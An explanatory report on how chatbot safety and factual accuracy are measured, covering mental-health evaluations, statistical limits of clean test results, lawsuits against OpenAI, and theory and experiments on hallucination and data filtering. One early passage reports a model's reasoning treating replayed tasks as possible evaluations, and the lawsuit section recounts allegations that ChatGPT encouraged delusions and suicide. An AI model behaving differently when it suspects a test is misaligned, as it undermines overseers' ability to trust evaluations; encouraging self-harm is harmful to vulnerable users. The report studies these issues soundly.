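OpenAI uses simulations like this for mental health, and found no statistically significant difference in the results between GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the smaller models in the family, and their predecessors. It also tests Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends, and reports significant gains.

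Testers can have a model play a user who is as persistent as they like, without putting a real person at risk. But a model playing a man with psychosis may not write as such a man would, and a simulation that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce months of daily conversation. The chatbot may also behave differently if it treats the conversation as a possible test. When OpenAI replayed tasks from its own programmers with Astra, the model's written reasoning showed signs of treating the task as a possible evaluation in 8.8% of the replays, compared with 0.75% of the original traffic. Those were coding tasks, so the figure for conversations about suicide could be quite different.

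The largest change in published scores came with the October 2025 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that the share of safe replies rose from 27% to 93% in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, from 51% to 98% in those showing unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, and from 87% to 93% in those where users expressed an intention to harm themselves. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, but a language model graded these replies.

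The low starting scores partly reflect how OpenAI chose the cases. Failures on the delusion set fell by 90%, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the company estimated an overall drop of 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, in replies that fell short of its standards. The update did not improve factual accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The share of questions answered wrongly, which OpenAI calls the hallucination rate, rose slightly from 49% to 52%.

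Newer models don't always do better. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model very rarely refused harmless requests, but that there was some deterioration in how it handled discussions of suicide and self-harm. The company largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions the model receives on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website. Another company's app that runs the same model without those instructions might not benefit, so anyone judging the risk needs to test the product people will use. In September, Anthropic described the safety results for Claude Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

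In medical conversations, an answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, grades replies against lists of things a good answer should contain. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2 out of 100, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its answers were about 45% shorter. OpenAI links the lower score to the shorter answers, which covered fewer of the listed details. A missing detail might be a useful tip about diet or a warning to go to hospital at once, and the total score doesn't distinguish between them. On a part of the test called HealthBench Consensus, GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 96.2 compared with 95.5.

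### What a test with no failures can prove

Suppose that a tester runs 3,000 conversations and finds no harmful answers at all. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual practice is to find the highest *p* that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

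If a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 3,000 tests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Suppose this hypothetical chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 harmful answers every day. That is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower or even zero, but 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule it out. To bring the limit down to 100 a day, the tester would need 3 million conversations without a failure.

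By the same rule, a chatbot with a perfect score on 400 prompts in the jailbreak tests could still have a failure rate of up to 0.75% on prompts of that kind.

All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations in question. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower than the limit if the tester picked unusually hard cases, but it could be higher if the tester picked easy ones or the grader missed some harmful answers.

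### Signs of crisis in real use

A random sample of real conversations would solve the problem of picking cases, but it would include few sensitive ones, because most conversations are about homework, recipes or code. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. For every million weekly users, that is about 1,500 people who may be planning suicide and 700 who may be having a psychotic or manic episode, though the groups may overlap.

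These figures estimate how many users may be in trouble, not how often ChatGPT makes things worse. They also depend on OpenAI's ability to recognise distress in text, so the count will miss users who hide a plan and might include users who are researching a novel.

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 3,000 messages would include only one or two of these, so a chatbot could handle every message in the sample well and still be bad at responding to people who are suicidal. Developers therefore collect difficult cases on purpose, even though the resulting scores don't measure how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

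A developer could instead have a model grade millions of real conversations, but false alarms become a problem. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations contain a harmful answer, and that the grader correctly classifies 99% of the harmful conversations and 99% of the harmless ones. It would correctly flag 990 conversations and wrongly flag 9,990, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. People would have to read the flagged conversations, or a sample of them, before anyone could report a believable rate.

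### Lawsuits over chatbot harms

The most detailed public accounts of harm come from court filings, which contain allegations rather than measurements. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that the attorneys general of eight American states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed against the company on October 14, 2026. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI released models after too little safety testing and that some of its safeguards are easy to get around.

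The eight complaints are not eight independent investigations. The states coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and large passages are identical.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Texas sued on similar grounds on October 23. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas also wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. The state is asking for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and an order barring minors from ChatGPT.

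Private individuals have sued too. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the legal news service MLex, lists seven suits in California whose claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence. According to Bernard and Hendrix, Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group involved in those cases, had already filed a dozen suits before it filed four more on the same day as the eight states.

In response to the states, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that no system can be perfect, that it will keep working with experts on further safeguards, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports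 that in an earlier case over a teenager's death, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help.

Even if every allegation were true, the number of lawsuits couldn't show how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers, because most people who receive one will never sue and some may not realise that the answer was harmful. The suits are more useful for deciding what to test. They describe long relationships between a chatbot and users who were already vulnerable, which are hard to reproduce with a list of forbidden requests. OpenAI's list of protections doesn't show the rate either, since a parental control can exist without working well. Texas is also asking the court to appoint an outside expert who would have to approve OpenAI's new models.

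## Why error-free training data still produces false statements

Even if curators could remove every false statement from the training data, a base model trained on the rest would still make false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

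False statements arise because developers use the same program to predict text and to write it. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor should assign them some probability, just as a phone keyboard is working correctly when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But when a program writes such a sentence by combining a plausible person, dish and restaurant, the sentence will nearly always be false.

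### From judging statements to making them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them:

1. They divide all the plausible statements on a subject into valid ones (*V*) and errors (*E*). For one person's birthday, the right date is valid and the other 364 are errors. "I don't know" is also valid. The training data contains only valid statements.
2. They define a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its statements come from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each one "valid" or "error".
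3. They turn the language model into a classifier that can take this test. The model already assigns a probability to every statement, so they label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.
4. They compare how often the model mislabels statements on the test with how often it produces errors when it writes.

The result is their Theorem 1:

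share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of test statements mislabelled) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Each kind of mistake on the test corresponds to a problem in the model's writing. If the model gives a false statement a high probability, it will label it valid and will also tend to write it. Because probabilities add up to one, giving a true statement too low a probability leaves more for other statements, and most other plausible statements are false. The factor of 2 appears because true statements make up only half of the test.

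The term |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is tiny for birthdays but at least 1 for a yes-or-no question, which makes this version of the bound useless there. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the share of real text those statements make up.

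For example, suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training data covers 800 of them. The model has memorised those 800 dates. For the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

On the test, the model correctly labels the 800 memorised statements valid. Each of its guesses has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so it labels them all errors, including the 200 that are true. Those 200 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the model mislabels 10% of the whole test. |*V*|/|*E*| is 1/364, or about 0.3%. δ is zero because the model gives 80% of its probability to the memorised statements, which make up 80% of real text. By Theorem 1, at least 19.7% of the model's statements must be false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because the model writes about an unfamiliar person 20% of the time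 and picks the wrong date 364 times out of 365.

If the model outputs "I don't know" instead of guessing, it still fails to recognise the 200 true dates on the test, but it no longer writes anything false. The theorem still holds because δ has risen to 20%. The model gives all of its probability to statements it labels valid, which now include "I don't know", but those statements make up only 80% of real text.

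### Why pretraining discourages abstention

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out to be true. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For each piece of real text, the model receives a penalty, called the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that text. The abstaining model in the example gives the 200 unfamiliar birthdays a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite when one of them appears. The guessing model gives each true date a probability of 1 in 365, so its loss is finite and pretraining favours it.

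Kalai and colleagues also give a more general reason to expect a small δ. Suppose the statements that a model labels valid make up 80% of real text, but the model gives them 90% of its probability, so δ is 0.1. Scaling their probabilities down slightly, and everything else up, would reduce the loss, at an initial rate of exactly δ. As long as δ isn't zero, this easy improvement remains, and a model flexible enough to make it should do so during training.

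Some evidence suggests that base models are calibrated. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was right on a multiple-choice exam about as often as its probabilities implied, and that its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely after post-training. Choosing among four options is a much narrower task than writing freely, so this is only indirect support for a small δ.

### Facts that appear only once

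Applying the theorem to a real corpus requires knowing how much true text concerns facts the corpus doesn't contain. Nobody can count these facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share of the text. If we remove a random example from the training data, the fact it states will be missing from the remaining data only if it originally appeared exactly once. The share of examples whose facts appear only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example from the same source will state a new fact.

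Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. It is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If 80 of 100 examples are about the birthdays of ten famous people and the other 20 are each about a different obscure person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 30 people appear only once.

Their Theorem 3 uses the singleton rate to set a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts. The proof relies on the fact that training can't depend on answers that the model never saw. One could choose the birthdays of the missing people at random after training, and the model would be exactly the same. On test statements about those people it can therefore do no better than a coin toss on average. Doubling that 50% failure rate, as in Theorem 1, gives the whole share of text about missing people, which the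 singleton rate estimates. With at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question (or the smallest number, if it varies). For birthdays, |*E*| is 364, so the second term is about 0.5%. With 100 million examples, the third term is 145.5/10,000, or about 1.5%. If the singleton rate is 20%, the minimum error rate is therefore about 18% minus the miscalibration δ.

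| Training examples | Third term | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242% | none (−222%) |
| 100,000 | 33% | none (−13%) |
| 1 million | 12% | 8% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18% |

With 1,000 examples the bound is negative, which makes it useless because an error rate can't be below zero. It becomes positive only at about 330,000 examples. This doesn't mean small training sets are safer. The bound is lower for them because its third term allows for bad luck in which facts appear once, and luck matters more in a small sample.

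The bound is also close to the best possible. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that, like the one in the example above, memorises the answers it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%. Real models can have higher error rates for reasons unrelated to singletons.

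Kalai and colleagues chose 20% as an illustration, and the true rate must vary widely by subject. It is close to zero for the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong, but may be high for dates in obituaries or details in the notes of town meetings. Kalai and Vempala guess that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what, and where, state something that appears nowhere else.

Some forms of curation may increase the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers work hard to remove duplicates. If thirty websites reprint the same obituary, deduplication may leave only one copy, making the date of death a singleton. Deduplication would not remove independently written articles about the same person, so the effect should be greatest for facts that spread only by copying.

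The theorem also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it comes up in the training data. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and expect higher error rates when the assumption doesn't hold. But the rate could be lower if most users ask about famous people and well-known events.

### Changing the singleton rate on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on bigram models, which are simple enough to train by the thousand. A bigram model chooses each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. The training data consisted of film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily combine parts of two true records into a false one, for example by following "drama" with the year of a different drama.

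Miao and Kearns changed the singleton rate by varying how often records were repeated in the training data. As the rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' output records that were false rose in roughly a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Under the theory, hallucination can rise more slowly than the singleton rate if miscalibration also rises, as it did in these models.

They then kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models. Counting 312 examples (about 6% of the training set) one extra time halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was largest when the singleton rate was high. It disappeared when they repeated every example, because that left the relative frequencies unchanged.

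Results were less consistent for language models closer to those behind chatbots. Miao and Kearns further trained four older models on 10,000 made-up biographies. In T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. The same repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, whose design is more like that of today's chatbots, but repeating examples early in training reduced it by 8% to 10%.

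Miao and Kearns argue that these results count against removing duplicates everywhere. But they measured hallucination in text the models generated freely, and a model can do well on that measure by sticking to the facts it has seen most often, which doesn't help a user who asks about somebody else. When Miao and Kearns asked T5-Small for particular facts, its error rate stayed about level after they began repeating examples, while a normally trained model's error rate continued to fall slowly. They also warn that a model may state the repeated facts where they don't belong.

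Curators could instead delete the singletons, but the model would then know even less about obscure subjects, and people would still ask about them. Deleting singletons could also make the model less useful for research. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and DNA sequence changes with particular effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with more singletons consistently made more discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that a discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement the model has never seen. Some unseen formulas are much more plausible than others, whereas the original theory treats all unseen statements as equally likely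 to be true.

### Errors on facts that the data repeats

Singletons can't explain errors about things the training data covers well. Theorem 1 still applies to these errors, because a model can mislabel statements for reasons other than missing facts.

One reason is that the model represents the text badly. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often chose each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction as it would if the sentence began with "He". On an even mix of the two sentences, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much clean text it was trained on.

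Newer models have had a similar problem with letters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered "2" or "3" every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI also got it wrong, with answers as high as 7. These models receive words as tokens, in this case "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, then the data was not the main problem.

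Invented references are harder to explain. Authors want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, a university page and several indexes. References should therefore have a low singleton rate, yet chatbots are notorious for making them up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else it has to learn. An ordinary database of titles, built from the same training data, would be more reliable.

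A model can also fail to use facts it has learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out, and the model must choose the other. For example, a question might ask whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the important modern physicist who was not the author of special relativity. A model that associates relativity with Einstein strongly enough may overlook the "not" and choose Einstein.

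Hu and colleagues tested four models, each at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, and found error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. They also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both of these simpler questions correctly. When they put the scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

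The 80% figure understates the importance of missing knowledge. It comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered both simpler questions correctly about 98% of the time, so most of its errors were bound to occur in those cases. But it was about ten times as likely to choose the wrong scientist when it had missed at least one of the simpler questions. The models also had to pick one of two names, in questions designed to be confusing. The study shows that several leading models can fail this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

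Kalai and colleagues list other causes in the preprint, including questions unlike anything in the training data, problems that take too long to compute (such as breaking a good cipher) and falsehoods the model copied from its training data. Removing false statements from the data directly fixes only the last of these.

### Adding "I don't know" to the training data

Kalai and colleagues conclude that removing errors from the training data and adding examples of abstention would not resolve most hallucinations. Their proof assumes error-free data, so its result still applies after errors are removed. The reason adding abstentions wouldn't work is less obvious.

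One mathematical model of arbitrary facts assumes that training examples give the correct answer to each question with a certain probability and "I don't know" the rest of the time. A calibrated language model learns to abstain at the same rate. If one in ten examples about any person's birthday is an abstention, the language model will abstain one time in ten when asked for Einstein's birthday, even though it knows the date. It will also abstain one time in ten when asked about a person who doesn't appear in its training data, and make up a date the other nine times.

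Abstentions, such as "I don't know", are more useful in training data when they are paired with questions the model won't be able to answer. To pair them this way before pretraining, curators would have to predict which facts the model will fail to learn from trillions of tokens. After pretraining, developers can ask the model questions and see which ones it gets wrong, so post-training is a better stage for teaching abstention.

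The argument is convincing for arbitrary facts in a base model. The claim about "most" hallucinations goes further than the proof, because it depends on what share of a chatbot's false statements concern such facts. The letter-counting and scientist examples don't concern them, although cleaner data wouldn't obviously have prevented those errors either.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their result applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. The 2025 preprint gives a simple example of a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala said in a talk on the same work,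 *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to have proved the opposite in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using a method called diagonalisation. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the right answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. If model 1 answers "7" to question 1, for example, the right answer might be "8". Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If they instead choose each right answer to differ from the answers of the model with that number and all earlier models, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

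The mathematics is sound, but the researchers chose the right answers in this proof to contradict the models. For any list of models, some imaginary set of truths exists that none of them has fully learned. It doesn't follow that every model must be wrong about the actual symbol for gold. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they list real problems too hard for any fast program, such as writing out every string of a given length from a two-letter alphabet. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model soon runs out of time, but it could report this instead of giving a wrong list.

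The proof also assumes that each question has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, but they maintain that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong "in some formal world", which again need not be the real one. They also say their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can get information from elsewhere, such as a database.

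Two later papers, *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), rely on the same construction. The second acknowledges that the proof needs a set of right answers defined independently of the listed models.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof but argue that it can't explain the errors people actually see. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have a tiny chance of being wrong on the next one. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anyone will ever ask one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, given enough good data. This result makes the diagonal proof less worrying, but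 it helps less with singletons, because there may be no more data to collect about a person whose birthday appears in a single obituary.

A more serious limit comes from questions that no program can always answer correctly, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running. A system that must answer "yes" or "no" to every such question will sometimes be wrong, even though each question has a correct answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines what happens when the system may also abstain. It can then avoid all errors, but only by abstaining on some questions that have answers. For instance, no program that always gives a reply can say "yes" to every statement that the standard rules of arithmetic prove and "no" to every statement that they disprove. Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result and does not estimate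 how often real chatbots hallucinate.

Giving up calibration does not prevent errors if the model still guesses. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, returned to the original 2024 setting and studied the probability a model gives to statements that were not in its training data. They proved that a model that produces such statements will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone can't eliminate the problem while the model keeps producing them. Their proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a new sum and be right.

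A system that is free to abstain can therefore avoid hallucinating, but it will leave some questions unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon showed this trade-off on AA-Omniscience, where it was rarely wrong but left many questions without a fully correct answer. Kalai and colleagues think many chatbots guess more than they need to because most tests give no credit for saying "I don't know".

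## Selecting training data and enlarging models for factual accuracy

A model can't recall a fact that was missing from its training data, so a developer who filters text to remove errors also has to consider which facts go with them. Filters discard most of the web. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five common filters to a random sample of Common Crawl and counted the tokens that survived:

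| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Not too repetitive | 45.3% |
| Written in English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb: all of these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Most of the text that filters discard would be of little use to an English chatbot, because it is in other languages, garbled or copied from elsewhere. But the filters also remove some pages containing facts that appear in few other places.

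If a filter keeps each page with probability *k*, regardless of what the page says, the chance that it discards all *n* pages that state a particular fact is (1 − *k*)ⁿ.

| Pages that state the fact | Chance of losing it if the filter keeps 13% | Chance of losing it if the filter keeps 2.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 98% |
| 10 | 25% | 81% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 12% |

These figures probably overstate the loss, because real filters don't pick pages at random. They are much more likely to keep a clear English article about an obscure painter than a page of spam. But a filter may also remove all the pages about an obscure subject, for example if the only accounts of a village's history are on old websites whose layout breaks one of its rules.

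In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models scored near chance on medical exam questions after medical text had been filtered out of their training data. Quality filters remove less, but by thinning out the pages on obscure subjects they can raise the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once in the training data), and with it the minimum error rate for a model that guesses.

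### What quality filters improve

Filters are useful when a developer can train on only part of the web. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on 172 billion tokens that were either filtered or picked at random. Their filter sorts similar documents into groups and has a larger model grade up to 100 documents from each group. It keeps the whole group if the average grade is clearly high, discards it if the average is clearly low, and otherwise splits the group and repeats the process.

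For the same amount of computing, the filtered data raised scores on eight general benchmarks by an average of 1% to 5%. These are relative gains, so a model that scored 50% without the filter would score at most 52.5% with it. The largest gains, 10% to 14%, were on ARC, a set of school science questions. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the gains were 1.5% or 4.5%, depending on the grading instructions.

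These tests are multiple-choice, so a model can score higher on them without becoming less likely to invent answers to open-ended questions.

It is also unclear what a quality classifier selects for. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) studies the usual kind, which is trained to distinguish a small collection of good text from ordinary web text. If a document is *g* times as likely to occur in the good collection as in ordinary web text, an ideal classifier gives it a score of *g*/(1 + *g*). A page can therefore score highly because it is unlike ordinary web text, even if it isn't typical of the good collection.

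Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on data that a classifier had filtered with increasing strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on the easier ARC questions, but often made the models worse at predicting text from the collection of good examples. For two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted this text less well than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers conclude that these filters work by removing bad data rather than by finding text that resembles the good examples. They also suggest that selecting text by the classifier's score is close to selecting for certain styles and subjects.

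Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, give another reason to be careful with benchmark gains. They trained French and English models on text that a classifier had selected for good writing. The classifier was trained on another model's grades, and factual reliability was one of the six grading criteria. A language model judging samples of the output preferred their models' writing to that of comparable models, but their models scored worse than most on benchmarks.

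Godey and colleagues then deliberately trained a version on the benchmarks' test questions, which made its scores competitive but its writing somewhat worse. They also found that common quality filters rate leaked test questions very highly. A strict filter can therefore increase the share of leaked questions in the training data and inflate benchmark scores.

### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues wanted to know how well a model could do with each dataset if computing power were unlimited. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens, repeating the same text many times. Their main comparison used the smallest sample, with and without the five filters.

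At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text never performed as well as the models trained on text from the looser filters. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on unfiltered text outperformed those trained on text from any of the five filters after enough training, and larger models needed less training to do so.

The unfiltered sample still gave better results when Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, as long as the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Those 100 million tokens were more than the RefinedWeb filters had left, which helps answer the objection that the strictest filter left too little text to learn from, only about 14 million tokens.

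Even seemingly worthless text, with its words in random order, helped. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within extra web documents and added these documents to the training sample. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model made better predictions with the additions than without them, except when the added text was eight times the size of the original sample. With that much added, the largest amount tested, the model had not caught up when training stopped. A shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that they are connected.

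These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now. Larger samples needed more training passes before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, but ten over a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times the size of the largest sample they tested. They estimate that unfiltered text from it would outperform text selected by the RefinedWeb filters at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs.

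They also measured how well the models predicted text and how they scored on three general benchmarks, not how often they said false things. A model that gets better at predicting web text could also get better at predicting the myths in it. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital if it were trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen."

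They argue that such text is rare. For questions in four academic subjects, they searched Common Crawl for relevant documents and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each one supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In astronomy the averages were 2.03 and 0.14, and in world religions no document contradicted the answer. This is reassuring about textbook facts, but the share of contradicting documents could be much higher for health rumours or celebrity gossip.

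Mohri and colleagues also derive a condition for when a filter makes a well-trained model more accurate. In their simplified account, the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. Let *p* be the share that gives the right answer, *t* the fraction of that text that the filter keeps, and *f* the fraction of the wrong text that it keeps. After filtering, the probability of the right answer is:

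*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*/*t*)

If 90% of the relevant pages are correct and a filter is half as likely to keep an incorrect page as a correct one, the share of correct pages rises to about 95%. If the filter keeps both kinds equally often, the share stays at 90%, however much text it removes. If it is twice as likely to keep the incorrect pages, perhaps because professional writers produced them, the share falls to about 82%. A filter reduces false statements only if it keeps correct pages more often than incorrect ones, so favoring good prose helps only to the extent that well-written pages are also more accurate.

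### Junk text and storage capacity

Junk data can also increase errors without containing any relevant falsehoods, by making useful facts harder for a model to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this effect in *Physics of Language Models* using biographies of invented people, with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They counted knowledge in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and identifying a birthday among 365 days takes about 8.5 bits.

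Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. The result held for models of several designs and a wide range of sizes. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. When the models were trained on each fact only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

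Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven-eighths of the training text junk. The junk consisted of biographies drawn from 100 million other invented people, so many that the models hardly ever saw the same person twice. The figures for junk in this table are approximate and follow from the ratios they report:

| Training text | Times the model saw each useful fact | Useful bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
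| No junk | 1,000 | 2 |
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 0.3 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 0.05 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 300 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | 0.5 |

At 100 exposures, junk cut the models' useful knowledge to a twentieth, even though they saw the useful facts just as often as before. But junk that described the same thousand people over and over did no harm. Many one-off details, such as product serial numbers, may therefore reduce a model's useful knowledge more than heavily repeated text does.

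In the last two rows, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, without any explanation of what it meant. The model still learned that text with this token was worth remembering. Developers could similarly put the website's name at the start of each page, which would keep the rare facts that a filter might delete.

These results can be partly reconciled with those of Mohri and colleagues. In both studies, junk did less damage when the models trained for longer, and Mohri and colleagues consider the findings consistent once the models are large enough. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk is also unusually useless, because learning one invented person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's, whereas a model may still learn some grammar or a few facts from a rejected web page.

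Neither approach does much for the rarest facts. A model sees a date that appears in one obituary far fewer than 100 times. A developer could have another model rewrite such pages many times, though this could introduce errors. The rewrites would need to vary. Allen-Zhu and Li report that when each biography always had the same sentences in the same order, the models memorised the text but could answer almost no questions about it.

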